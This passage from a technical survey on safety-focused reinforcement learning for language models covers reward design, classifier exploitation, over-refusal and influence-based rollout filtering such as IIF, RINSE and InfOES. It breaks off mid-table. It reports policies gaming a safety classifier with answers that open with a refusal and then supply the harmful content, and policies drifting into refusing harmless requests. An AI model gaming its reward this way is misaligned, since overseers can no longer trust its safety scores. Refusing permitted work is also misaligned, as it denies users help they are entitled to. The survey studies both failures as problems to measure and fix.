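**The reward can leave helpfulness out on harmful prompts.** Lee and colleagues kept the harm probability as the reward on harmful prompts and added a helpfulness score on harmless and borderline ones. The table gives their Llama results for two training runs per reward. HarmBench measures how often harmful requests succeed. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that models often refuse. AlpacaEval compares the trained model's answers to ordinary instructions with the starting model's answers.

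| Reward | HarmBench success | OR-Bench-Hard refusals | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Yes-or-no verdict | 16.3%, 16.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| Probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Probability plus helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |

On Llama, the helpfulness term gave the lowest harm and the best answers to ordinary instructions. It did not reliably prevent over-refusal, since one of the two runs refused 42.8% of the difficult harmless requests. Results on Qwen2.5-7B were weaker. Refusals rose from 17.9% to 70.2% and 26.6%, and the win rate stayed below 50%.

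Qwen3Guard's second experiment used a helpfulness model's score as the reward but capped it at −10 for unsafe answers and at −5 for refusals. Helpfulness therefore cannot make up for being unsafe, and a refusal ranks above an unsafe answer but below a decent safe one. WildGuard classified 98.1% of answers as safe and only 5.3% as refusals. However, a larger model acting as judge put safety at 86.5%, compared with 99.7% for the guard-only version. The policy that refused less was also less safe, but the difference was much smaller in WildGuard's results.

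*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a reward that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The reward is $h\cdot s$, the product of a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, each between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a well-explained refusal or a safer alternative. A seriously unsafe answer has $s=0$, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is.

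Multiplication does not remove the trade-off for borderline answers. One with $h=0.9$ and $s=0.5$ earns 0.45, which beats a fully safe answer with $h=0.4$.

Yuan and colleagues tested the approach by training one model with it and a matched model with conventional refusal training. Human reviewers compared the two models' answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% of the other's, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The two models also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning, so the reward may not explain all of the improvement.

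### Rewards built from written rules

A team can write down what a good answer looks like and have a model check each point, instead of asking annotators for an overall judgement. In this section, the rules in "rule-based rewards" are written safety guidelines. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) explains that the term now often means rewards that a program can verify, such as whether an answer has the right format.

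Mu and colleagues split OpenAI's guidelines into simple yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" and "the response contains judgmental language". A grader model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true of an answer, and the total reward is

$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from an ordinary helpfulness reward model. This is still a weighted sum, but nobody guesses the weights. Mu and colleagues generated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts, ranging from ideal to unacceptable, and fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked them correctly. The fitting loss for a pair is $\max(0,\,1+R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse})-R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better}))$, which reaches zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. If the helpfulness model gives a harmful answer 3 and an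 ideal refusal 1, the rules have to contribute 3 more points to the refusal than to the harmful answer.

People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions. In the human evaluation, 97.3% of the policy's answers contained no disallowed content, and it wrongly refused 3.0% of acceptable requests. It was slightly less safe than the policy trained on annotators' ratings, but far less prone to over-refusal. The evaluators were members of the research team who knew the guidelines well, so outsiders might have judged some answers differently.

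The method depends on a capable grader. The smallest grader Mu and colleagues tried judged 44% of the statements correctly and the largest 94%, and policies trained with small graders mostly learned to refuse. But changing a rule takes much less work than relabelling a dataset. Yuan and colleagues kept the written policy but simplified the scoring by giving the whole answer a safety score based on the guidelines for its category.

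### Rewards for parts of an answer

A single score at the end of a long answer does not show which sentence was toxic. An alternative is to score the text after every sentence and penalise the policy for each increase in toxicity. If the toxicity of the text so far is 0.05 after the first sentence, 0.90 after the second and 0.90 after the third, the three rewards are −0.05, −0.85 and 0. They add up to −0.90, the same as a single penalty at the end.

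Rewarding each sentence separately makes the penalty arrive earlier. With a single final score, the harmless third sentence is followed by a reward of −0.90, and the value function has to learn that this penalty was already due before the sentence began. With a reward after each sentence, the penalty comes right after the second, so the third isn't blamed for it. A perfect value function would produce the same advantages either way, so the practical benefit is a less noisy estimate of them, which should matter most for long answers.

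Standard GRPO cannot use this information, because it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If the answer as a whole scores below its group's average, the update makes the polite opening less likely along with the slur. Sentence-level scores can also be wrong, because a sentence that quotes an insult to condemn it can look toxic without its context.

There is little direct evidence on detoxification. The guard-only and ranked rewards in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* both check a model's private reasoning separately from its final answer and penalise the rollout if either is unsafe. No run checked the final answer alone, so the experiment does not show the effect of also checking the reasoning. The report also describes a version of the guard that classifies text token by token as a model writes it. This version could supply sentence-level rewards, although Alibaba built it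 for live monitoring.

Scoring separate qualities of an answer, such as safety, is more common than scoring separate parts of its text. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) trains one reward model to predict several scores, including safety, and combines them into a single reward for GRPO. The separate scores make it easier to see why an answer scored badly, but the update still applies the same reward to the whole answer.

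### When the policy exploits the classifier

The policy drifts towards text that the reward overrates. This drift becomes reward over-optimisation when the reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse.

Lee and colleagues found signs of this when they replaced Jev with WildGuard as the source of the reward. In one run, harmful answers to harmful prompts fell from 8.8% to 0.4%, as measured by Qwen3Guard. But answers that a third judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, classified as harmful and WildGuard confidently passed rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of the total. Most of them began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard flagged only 18 of 310 such answers as unsafe. The rise in the second run was smaller and not statistically significant.

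Exploitation shows up in the logs when the reward and perhaps one independent judge's scores keep improving while another judge's scores get worse. Two outside judges are therefore safer than one, and someone should regularly read the highest-scoring answers to harmful prompts. It also helps to track the amount of harm that the reward misses, not only its share of the remaining harm. In the main Llama run with Jev's probabilities, the amount missed fell by more than half, but its share rose from 14% to 18% because training removed the harm that the reward detected even faster.

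An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, so that the policy can't earn a high reward by exploiting the errors of just one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tests two cautious ways of combining the scores. Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation takes the average and subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance, which is large when the models disagree.

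Suppose four models give an abusive answer 2 points and the fifth gives it −3, while all five give a polite answer 1 point. Both answers average 1. The abusive answer's worst-case score is −3, and its uncertainty-weighted score with $\lambda=0.5$ is −1, so both cautious methods rank the polite answer higher.

Coste and colleagues used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement and trained sets of five small ones on its labels, a quarter of which they deliberately flipped. With PPO, both cautious methods reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without a noticeable loss of performance. The experiment measured general answer quality, so it supports the method for toxicity only indirectly. Running five reward models also takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) proposes a version that needs less,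 in which the models share everything except their final layer and the lowest score is again used as the reward.

Strengthening the KL penalty is the easiest remedy to try, because it changes only one number. In experiments by Coste and colleagues, a single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to stop over-optimisation, twenty times the penalty needed with ensembles of reward models, and performance clearly suffered.

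Lee and colleagues also varied the penalty in Llama runs that used Jev's probabilities as the reward. Raising $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.01 and halving the learning rate gave AlpacaEval win rates of 37.0% and 35.5%, compared with 22.7% and 34.1%. But late in training, Qwen3Guard still classified 5.9% of the answers to harmful prompts as harmful, compared with 3.0% and 4.0%. HarmBench did not show this drawback. A stronger penalty also slows detoxification if the starting model is abusive.

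### When the policy becomes evasive

Evasiveness is easy to overlook because every safety measure improves. The reward rises, toxicity falls and the judges agree that the answers are safer. But the model also refuses more harmless prompts, gives less diverse answers and has a lower win rate on ordinary instructions. These changes will appear in the logs only if the evaluation includes harmless requests.

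GRPO can also get stuck producing only refusals. If all the answers to a prompt are refusals with the same score, their advantages are zero, so the reward does not push the policy away from refusing. A rising share of groups with identical rewards is an early warning of this problem, although it can also mean that the policy has learned to answer safely.

The best-supported remedy is to reward useful answers, as the helpfulness term did on Llama and the ranked reward did on Qwen3-4B. An ensemble of safety models would not help, since a refusal scores well with all of them. For systems that rewrite toxic text, *Text Detoxification* (2025) trains with GRPO on a reward that combines a non-toxicity score with a measure of how well the new sentence keeps the original meaning. This lowers the policy's reward for replacing an insult with something bland and unrelated.

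Testing only the final model can hide how unstable these runs are. In one of Lee and colleagues' Llama runs, which used yes-or-no verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, the HarmBench success rate was 73% at step 100, 1.7% at step 200 and 7.7% at step 300.

### Blind spots inherited from labels

A reward model also learns its annotators' mistakes. When Mu and colleagues asked people to rank answers about self-harm, some favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people in other countries. A policy trained on such labels learns to give the number to users wherever they are. Toxicity classifiers' demographic and dialect biases enter the reward in the same way.

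These faults do not appear in the logs if the judges learned from similar labels. Before training, Lee and colleagues tested Jev on answers that people had labelled, and it confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 15 of those 30, and WildGuard missed 16. If its errors had been independent of Jev's, Llama Guard 3 would have confidently missed about 3. Combining Jev with another guard would therefore catch about half of Jev's confident misses at best. Ensembles whose members differ only in their random seeds, like those of Coste and colleagues, have even less protection against a mistake that all the labels share.

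Stronger models may not catch the harmful answers that Jev misses. Two annotators checked 200 answers from late in training, and 10 that Jev had confidently passed were harmful according to their final labels. GPT-4o-mini caught none of the 10, and two much newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught one. The number is small and the cases were hard, since none of the 10 had been called harmful by both annotators. Automatic judges can also overestimate how much harm Jev misses. Only 13.3% of the answers that Qwen3Guard had flagged and Jev had passed were harmful according to the final labels.

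**Retraining on new rollouts.** The obvious remedy is to sample recent high-scoring answers, have people label them and retrain the reward model before continuing. The reward model then trains on the kind of text the policy now produces, which its original data may have lacked. Neither Coste and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested this, so its benefit for toxicity remains uncertain, and labels collected under the same instructions could repeat the old mistakes. Installing a newer version of the judge is no substitute for retraining. When Lee and colleagues repeated their test with an updated Jev, it still confidently missed 29 harmful answers, down from 30.

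Written rules can correct some of the faults a reward model learns from annotators, without new labels. Mu and colleagues added their rules to an overcautious reward model trained on annotators' ratings, and over-refusals fell by 16%.

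## Filtering rollouts before the update

A team can also leave the reward unchanged and choose which rollouts the policy learns from. The simplest filter removes every answer that a classifier labels toxic. This works when the policy only learns to imitate the remaining answers, but with PPO it also learns from bad answers, which the filter removes. Newer filters estimate how each rollout would change the policy and remove those that would make it worse. All the filters in this section choose rollouts once per batch, not at every update step.

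### Dropping answers that a classifier calls toxic

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a classifier discards the toxic ones, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the rest. If a model answers a provocative prompt politely 50% of the time, blandly 30% and with a slur 20%, a perfect classifier would leave a mixture of 62.5% polite and 37.5% bland answers. A model that imitated this mixture exactly would never write the slur. This works without toxic examples in the training data because raising the probability of the other answers lowers the probability of the slur.

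If $c(y)$ is the probability that the filter keeps answer $y$, the answers that remain follow the distribution

$$\pi_{\text{kept}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,c(y)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the share of all answers to the prompt that pass. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) uses the same formula for filtering a model's output without further training, and proves a limit on the cost. If the filter keeps every text with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the loss per token on a text of $n$ tokens rises by at most $-\ln(\varepsilon)/n$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 100 tokens, that is 0.023.

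Even within this limit, a harmless 100-token text that the classifier wrongly flags could become almost ten times less likely while its loss per token rises by only about 0.02. Perplexity will therefore not show that a filter has removed a dialect or a topic.

Filtering also slightly increases the proportion of undetected toxic answers in the data. If the classifier misses half of the answers containing slurs in the example, the missed answers rise from 10% of the policy's answers to 11% of the training data.

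The closest evidence on toxicity comes from filtering human-written text rather than rollouts. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman et al., 2020) continued GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 non-toxic web documents. The model became less toxic, but it could still produce toxic text when given toxic prompts.

The same filter helps much less in PPO. Suppose the reward is 1 for the polite and bland answers and −1 for the slur. The expected reward is 0.6, so the advantage is +0.4 for each of the first two answers and −1.6 for the slur. In a policy with one adjustable logit per answer, the unfiltered batch lowers the slur's logit by 0.32 per unit of learning rate. The slur rollouts contribute 0.256 of that, so deleting them removes 80% of the push against the slur. The remaining 0.064 comes from the other two answers becoming more likely.

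The problem gets worse if the value function also trains on the filtered batch. It learns to predict a reward of 1, so the remaining advantages fall to zero and the push disappears. The same happens in GRPO if the filter runs before the advantages are calculated and the remaining answers all score the same.

No published experiment seems to test this filter inside PPO on toxic text, so the evidence comes from other tasks. The closest is *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), which trains policies on preferences between pairs of recorded segments of behaviour. In one experiment, leaving out every pair in which the preferred segment was unsafe, including pairs in which both were, significantly reduced performance, and the method failed to learn safe behaviour.

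Work on reasoning, where a program can check whether an answer is correct, also mostly supports keeping wrong answers in training. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that training only on correct answers quickly made the model's output less varied and its answers shorter. Training only on wrong answers kept the output varied and helped performance on new problems, but the best reasoning needed both kinds. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) looks at GRPO groups in which every answer is wrong, which normally contribute nothing to the update. It derives the gradient from maximum likelihood instead and finds an extra term for wrong answers, so discarding these groups loses part of the training signal.

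There is also a case for dropping bad answers. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) cites earlier work on conventional reinforcement learning that updates only on good actions. *EFRame* (2025) does something similar for hard prompts. After a first round of sampling, where it does not apply this filter, it samples extra answers and discards all the wrong ones, which make up over 95% of the extra samples, because they could outweigh the few correct ones. In detoxification, toxic answers are usually rare, so this argument for filtering does not apply.

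### Scoring a rollout by its effect on the policy

Yuzheng Hu and colleagues developed Iterative Influence-Based Filtering (IIF), which removes rollouts according to their effect on training, whatever their text contains. It adapts TracIn, a method that Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020 for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training examples. TracIn relies on a standard approximation. If training moves the parameters $\theta$ a small distance $\eta$ in the direction $g$, any smooth function $f$ of the parameters changes by about

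$$f(\theta+\eta g)-f(\theta)\approx \eta\,\nabla f(\theta)\cdot g$$

Here $f$ is the target function, a number we want training to raise, and its gradient $\nabla f$ is the target gradient. The vector $g$ is the direction in which one rollout would move the policy. The dot denotes the inner product, the sum of the products of matching components. For a fixed $\eta$, this inner product is the rollout's influence score. Training on the rollout is expected to raise $f$ if the score is positive and lower it if the score is negative.

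TracIn adds up these products over every step that used the example. That is awkward in RLHF, because a rollout also changes the policy that writes all later rollouts. IIF avoids the problem by treating each round separately:

1. The policy samples a batch, and the reward model and value function produce rewards and advantages as usual.
2. IIF computes the target gradient from this same batch, so it needs no extra samples.
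3. It computes the gradient of the PPO objective for each rollout and takes the inner product with the target gradient.
4. It removes the rollouts with negative scores, or only the worst of them.
5. PPO takes its update steps on the rest, and the new policy samples the next batch.

All the scores use the parameters from the start of the round, which avoids an extra pass through training. Storing a separate gradient for every rollout would take far too much memory for a model with 2.7 billion parameters, so IIF uses the ghost dot product to compute the inner products without storing those gradients.

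The target function for language models is

$$f^{\text{seq}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,A_{\text{last}}(x,y)\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that sampled the batch and $A_{\text{last}}$ is the advantage at the answer's last token. The advantages stay fixed, so raising $f^{\text{seq}}$ means making answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

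IIF can keep toxic rollouts. Training on a toxic answer with a negative advantage makes that answer less likely, which is also the aim of the target, so its score is normally positive and it stays in the batch.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the policy has only two parameters, the target gradient is $(1,0)$, and the batch has four rollouts.

| Rollout | Gradient | Influence score | Decision |
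|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(2,\,1)$ | 2 | keep |
| 2 | $(-1,\,3)$ | −1 | remove |
| 3 | $(0.5,\,-1)$ | 0.5 | keep |
| 4 | $(-0.5,\,-1)$ | −0.5 | remove |

The mean of all four gradients is $(0.25,\,0.5)$, so an ordinary step moves the policy twice as far along the second coordinate as along the first, which is the one that raises the target. The mean of the gradients for rollouts 1 and 3 is $(1.25,\,0)$, so a filtered step at the same learning rate should raise the target five times as much.

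If two rollouts have gradients $(1,5)$ and $(-0.1,-5)$, their mean is $(0.45,0)$. The sideways components cancel exactly only because of the numbers in this example. Removing the second rollout for its slightly negative score leaves $(1,5)$, a step with a large sideways component. Influence scores measure each rollout separately, so they miss cases in which two rollouts balance each other.

### Why the target uses the whole answer

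For game-like tasks, Hu and colleagues used a target that weights each action by its own advantage, and the equivalent for a language model weights each token this way. In the detoxification task, training with the token-level target improved faster than PPO at first but soon levelled off and ended no better. The sequence-level target did clearly better on both training reward and test toxicity.

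Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the two rewards in RLHF. A token-level target combines the classifier's score with the KL penalties on every token, so a rollout can score well by staying close to the reference model. The sequence-level target emphasizes the classifier's score, which is assigned at the last token.

The last token's advantage is also probably the most reliable, because the final reward is already known and only the value function's prediction subtracted from it can be wrong. The estimates for earlier tokens can also depend on the value function's prediction of future reward.

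### The detoxification run

Hu and colleagues compared IIF with ordinary PPO on GPT-Neo 2.7B, with three random seeds each. IIF removed about half of every batch. The policies trained with IIF reached a higher reward and lower toxicity on the Wiki-Toxic prompts, as measured by the Danish judge.

| Seconds per round | PPO | IIF |
|---|---|---|
| Generating and scoring answers | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Forward pass | 1.0 | 1.0 |
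| Influence scores | none | 2.2 |
| Update steps | 85.6 | 40.4 |
| Total | 88.2 | 45.3 |

IIF matched PPO's reward in about 33% as many rounds. Each round also took half the time, so IIF needed 17% of PPO's running time. It went on to reach a higher reward in 25% of PPO's running time, the fourfold speed-up that Hu and colleagues report.

Much of the time saved depends on this task. The answers are only 30 tokens long, so update steps take nearly all the time, and halving the batch halves the time each round takes. A chat model that writes hundreds of tokens per answer spends much more of its time generating text. IIF can't reduce that time within a round because it has to generate an answer before scoring it, though needing fewer rounds would still help.

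### What the control tasks add

Hu and colleagues also ran IIF on six simulated tasks, such as landing a spacecraft and driving on a motorway. IIF matched PPO in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. These tasks have little to do with language, but they allow experiments that would take a lot of compute on a large model.

One experiment removed randomly chosen records instead of low-scoring ones. This did much worse than ordinary PPO, so the benefit of IIF does not come simply from training on less data.

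Hu and colleagues also tested a simpler rule, which was to remove records whose advantage had the wrong sign, as the most harmful records in FrozenLake often did. To find these records, they estimated the true advantages by averaging over repeated visits to the same position, a second estimate that IIF does not need. The rule worked about as well as IIF in FrozenLake, which has few positions, but did worse than PPO in MiniGrid, which has many more. One likely reason is that the agent rarely visited the same position twice in MiniGrid, so the estimates were too noisy. The rule is therefore very unlikely to work for a language model, which almost never writes the same text twice.

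The third experiment varied how many of the negative records to remove. The table shows the average reduction in rounds compared with PPO.

| Negative records removed | FrozenLake | Acrobot | MiniGrid | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 24% | 29% | 68% | 28% |
| 25% | 31% | 35% | 60% | 23% |
| 50% | 34% | 37% | 67% | 10% |
| 100% | 33% | 35% | 75% | 9% |

Removing every negative record was the fastest option only in MiniGrid, and in LunarLander it lost most of the benefit. Hu and colleagues also saw less stable training and lower final returns with this setting. They suspect the cause is the interaction between records described above, which scores for individual records don't capture. For their main results, they chose the best share to remove for each task, from 6.25% to 50%. Ordinary PPO has no such setting to tune, so this choice somewhat favours IIF.

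The detoxification run removed all the negative records, and no results were reported for removing a smaller share. Removing fewer might therefore work better, although each round would then take longer. A new run could reasonably start by removing the worst 10% to 25% of the negative records and increase the share only if judged toxicity keeps falling.

### Following a rollout's influence across rounds

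IIF scores a rollout only by its effect in the current round, but that effect can change later. Suppose a rollout moves two parameters by $(0.5,\,-0.6)$ and the target gradient is $(1,1)$. Its influence score is −0.1, so IIF would remove it. Now suppose each further round of training leaves 90% of the first shift and 50% of the second. After two rounds the shift is $(0.405,\,-0.15)$ and its influence is about +0.26, so the rollout was worth keeping.

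Liu and colleagues found such cases in LunarLander, where some actions that steadied the spacecraft looked harmful at first but helped later. To measure long-term influence, they start from a thought experiment: remove one record, run all the later training again, and compare the final policies. Doing this for every record would be hopelessly expensive. Their method, RL-IF, estimates the result by tracking how the shift $\Delta$ that a record causes changes from one update step to the next:

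$$\Delta_{\text{next}}=\left(I-\frac{\eta}{b}H\right)\Delta$$

The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss summed over the $b$ records in the step. The learning rate is $\eta$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The formula shrinks or stretches the shift by different amounts in different directions, as in the example. The influence is the inner product of the final shift and the target gradient at the final policy. Working backwards from that policy gives every record's score in a single pass.

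The full version of RL-IF has a second term for the sampling effect, which occurs because a changed policy produces different rollouts. Omitting this term made almost no difference in Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated walking tasks.

To check the estimates, Liu and colleagues removed random groups of records, retrained, and compared the results with the predictions. RL-IF's rank correlations were low, at 0.19 in Ant and 0.22 in HalfCheetah, but better than TracIn's 0.06 and 0.14. In FrozenLake, where they tested single records, the full version had a correlation of 0.69. The version without the sampling term had 0.46 and TracIn had 0.54, but the errors were too large to separate these two. They made these checks only on control tasks, so it is unclear how accurate the scores are for a language model.

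RINSE filters rollouts using the version of these scores that omits the sampling term and takes less compute. It first runs ordinary PPO for a few rounds, two in the detoxification task. It then scores every rollout from those rounds by its effect on the last policy, removes the worst, and retrains from the starting policy on the rest. Because the first run's policies generated the answers used in the second run, a KL penalty keeps each new policy close to the one before it.

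In the detoxification task, RINSE reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as PPO in running time, even though each step took about 1.5 times as long. It was also more than twice as fast as IIF. At the same level of toxicity, its text was at least as good as the baseline's. Its median perplexity was 43.4, compared with 50.5 for the baseline, although with three seeds that difference is little more than its standard error. Its distinct-2 score was 0.79, compared with 0.72.

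The comparison with IIF is less informative than it looks. In their rerun, Liu and colleagues gave both filters a discard ratio of 10% to treat them equally. But in the original detoxification run, IIF removed every rollout with a negative score, about half the batch. If the ratio refers to the negative rollouts, as it appears to, IIF removed only about 5% of the batch in the rerun. It would then lose nearly all its time savings on update steps, and perhaps much of its effect on learning. In the rerun, IIF learned only slightly faster than PPO.

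For the control tasks, Liu and colleagues searched for the ratio that suited IIF best, but they describe no such search for the language model. Their other training settings also differed from those of the original run. The result therefore shows only that RINSE beats a very light version of IIF. A fair test would tune each filter's ratio separately and give both the same total running time. Pingbang Hu and colleagues also reran IIF in 2026 and compared it with methods that choose rollouts at every update step.

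RINSE needed 43% fewer rollouts than PPO on average across the six control tasks. But each round took 62% to 128% longer, so RINSE was slower than PPO overall in Ant and FrozenLake. It is therefore better suited to tasks where new rollouts are slow to collect than to tasks where the update steps take most of the time.

### Defining the target with a few chosen prompts

IIF takes its target from whatever prompts are in the batch. This works when every prompt concerns toxicity, but a typical RLHF batch also contains requests for recipes, code and homework help. *Influence-based Online Experience Selection for Effective RLHF* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate set of prompts to define the target. Its filter, InfOES, works with as few as eight prompts.

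In each round, the policy answers the eight prompts, choosing the most likely token at each step to reduce randomness. The reward model scores the answers, and InfOES computes a target gradient from the resulting advantages. It then scores every rollout in the training batch against that gradient and removes the lowest-scoring 15%. The target is harmlessness if the eight prompts are about harm, and helpfulness if they are ordinary requests.

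Gong and colleagues tested InfOES with PPO, GRPO and a similar algorithm called REINFORCE++, on TinyLlama-1.1B and Alpaca-7B. The table shows the average harmlessness reward with PPO. The mixed prompts include mathematics, programming and casual conversation.

| Training prompts | TinyLlama, PPO | TinyLlama, InfOES | Alpaca, PPO | Alpaca, InfOES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.94 | 4.14 | 4.50 | 4.61 |
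| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.01 | 4.10 | 4.66 | 4.75 |
| Mixed | 2.41 | 2.92 | 3.12 | 3.58 |

Across all algorithms, models and targets, InfOES scored higher than ordinary training in 34 of 36 comparisons, and it reached ordinary training's score in about 20% fewer steps. Many of the differences are small, and the results have no error bars. They are also reward-model scores, so the policy may have raised them by exploiting the reward model. Gong and colleagues used GPT-4 as an outside judge only to compare InfOES with other ways of selecting data, such as by length or perplexity. InfOES won most of the comparisons that were not ties.

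Another experiment trained each model on only a quarter of the rollouts. With the highest-scoring quarter, Alpaca's test reward was −0.82, compared with −1.29 for a random quarter and −2.21 before training. With the lowest-scoring quarter, it was −2.53, worse than before training. This is good evidence that the scores contain information about the reward.

The gains were largest on the mixed prompts, partly because InfOES removes rollouts on unrelated subjects. In one example, a failed answer to a mathematics problem scored −0.46 against the harmlessness target. Removing it helps if harmlessness is the only goal, but a team that also wants its assistant to learn mathematics would be discarding training data it needs. Gong and colleagues treated harmlessness and helpfulness as separate targets and left combining them to future work, so it is unknown whether InfOES makes a model more evasive.

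The choice of prompts matters more than their number. Using 16 or 32 instead of eight helped only slightly. Replacing some of the eight with random prompts from the mixed set did more damage:

- With no random prompts, the harmlessness reward was 2.92, compared with 2.41 for ordinary PPO.
- With one random prompt, it was 2.83.
- With two, it was 2.60.
- With four, it was 2.36, so the gain had disappeared.

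InfOES saved less time than IIF. On the mixed prompts, ordinary PPO took 414 minutes, including 331 spent generating answers. Gong and colleagues give a total of 367 minutes for InfOES, a saving of 11%. The parts they list add up to only 337 minutes, a saving of 19%, so one of the figures must be wrong. Either way, the result confirms that filtering saves much less time when generation takes up most of the training time.

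### Whether a filter can correct a wrong reward

All three filters use the reward model's scores to decide which rollouts are good for training. A filter can remove occasional errors in those scores, but it cannot detect errors that the reward model makes consistently.

Suppose ten rollouts contain the same slur and would each shift the policy along the same direction. Seven have a correct advantage of −1, which pushes the slur's probability down, and three have a mistaken advantage of +1, which pushes it up. The average push is −0.4, so the target gradient points away from the slur. The seven correct rollouts therefore get positive scores and the three mistaken ones get negative scores. Filtering out the mistaken rollouts strengthens the average push against the slur to −1.

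If seven of the ten rollouts are mistaken, the average push towards the slur is +0.4. The filter then removes the three correct rollouts, and the average rises to +1. A filter of this kind strengthens whichever direction most rollouts in the batch already push.

IIF is close to this simple case. At the start of a round, the new and old policies are identical, so PPO's clipping has no effect. Each rollout's gradient is its advantages multiplied by the gradients of its tokens' log probabilities. With the token-level target, the target gradient is essentially the average of these rollout gradients. The sequence-level target weights the tokens differently but uses the same answers and rewards.

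The choice of target can change which rollouts IIF keeps. In the earlier example with four rollouts, the target gradient was $(1,0)$, and IIF kept rollouts 1 and 3. If it used the batch average $(0.25,\,0.5)$ instead, it would keep rollouts 1 and 2, and the step would be $(0.5,\,2)$, which is mostly perpendicular to the original target.

The experiments fit this account. Hu and colleagues say that IIF's single combined gradient purifies the learning signal and amplifies PPO's gains. They also found that filtering can fail when PPO stops making progress. In one round of the motorway task, PPO's performance dipped, and removing the records with negative scores made the result worse. Their evidence about harmful records concerns advantages that the value function misestimated. The rewards in those games were correct by definition, so the experiments do not test whether IIF works with a faulty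 reward model.

Gong and colleagues give two examples that do involve a learned reward. In the first, a user asked which car parts to steal, and the model listed some. The reward model gave this answer −4.375, and InfOES gave it an influence score of +0.50 and kept it as an example of what to avoid. In the second, a user asked how to humiliate someone with a joke, and the model advised kindness instead. The reward model wrongly gave this answer a low reward of −1.02. InfOES gave it an influence score of −0.53, low enough for the filter to remove it as a harmful rollout.

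A toxicity filter would have done the opposite in both cases, deleting the list of car parts, which was a useful negative example, and keeping the kind answer, which the low reward would then have made less likely. The examples show that an influence score can catch a single wrong reward when that reward conflicts with the eight target prompts. But Gong and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations and do not say how often InfOES gets such cases right.

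InfOES cannot correct a consistent fault in the reward model, even with separate prompts, because the same reward model scores the answers to those prompts. If it overrates polite insults everywhere, it will overrate them in the target too. Correcting this takes information from outside the reward model, such as a target gradient based on answers labelled by hand. None of the three studies tried this.

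A team that uses one of these filters can check which errors it removes by labelling a small sample of the kept and removed rollouts each round, without seeing their rewards. The team can then track how many toxic rollouts with a positive advantage the filter kept, and how many with a negative advantage it removed. If the first count keeps rising, the filter is strengthening the reward model's mistakes, and if the second does, it is discarding the examples that correct them.

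## Selecting rollouts at every update step

IIF is an offline method that scores a batch once, before PPO's update steps begin. Online selection rescores the rollouts at every step, because each step changes the policy. In detoxification runs by Pingbang Hu and colleagues, online selection reduced toxicity in fewer than half as many rounds as IIF, and final toxicity was about a tenth of ordinary PPO's. They did not measure whether the text stayed fluent and varied, so part of this gain may come from the policy drifting further from the reference model.

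Each round in these runs made four passes over 256 rollouts in mini-batches of four, so IIF used a single set of scores for up to 256 steps. Clipping alone can make a score out of date, because a rollout that has reached the clipping limit no longer contributes a gradient, even though its original score still marks it as useful.

### A target direction and a set of allowed directions

*Dr. Post-Training*, short for "data-regularized post-training", describes each update step as a compromise between two kinds of data. A small set of target data shows which direction would improve the result, but the estimate is noisy. The training rollouts give a steadier signal that may point somewhere slightly different. The method estimates the target gradient, then takes the closest step that the training rollouts allow:

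$$u=\arg\min_{v\in U}\;\lVert v-\hat g\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat g$ is the estimated target gradient, $U$ is the set of allowed directions and $u$ is the direction of the step. Only the training rollouts determine $U$.

The formula follows from a standard bound. If the gradient of the target function changes at a rate of at most $L$, a step $\eta v$ raises the function by at least $\eta\, g\cdot v-\tfrac{1}{2}L\eta^2\lVert v\rVert^2$, where $g$ is the true target gradient. The first term grows as $v$ aligns with $g$, and the second is a penalty on long steps. At a learning rate of $\eta=1/L$, the allowed direction that maximises this bound is the one nearest to $g$. Since $g$ is unknown, the method uses $\hat g$ instead.

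Four choices of $U$ give four kinds of update. The last column gives an upper limit on how much noise in the target data can affect each update.

| Update | Allowed directions | Exposure to target noise |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | only the average over the mini-batch | 0 |
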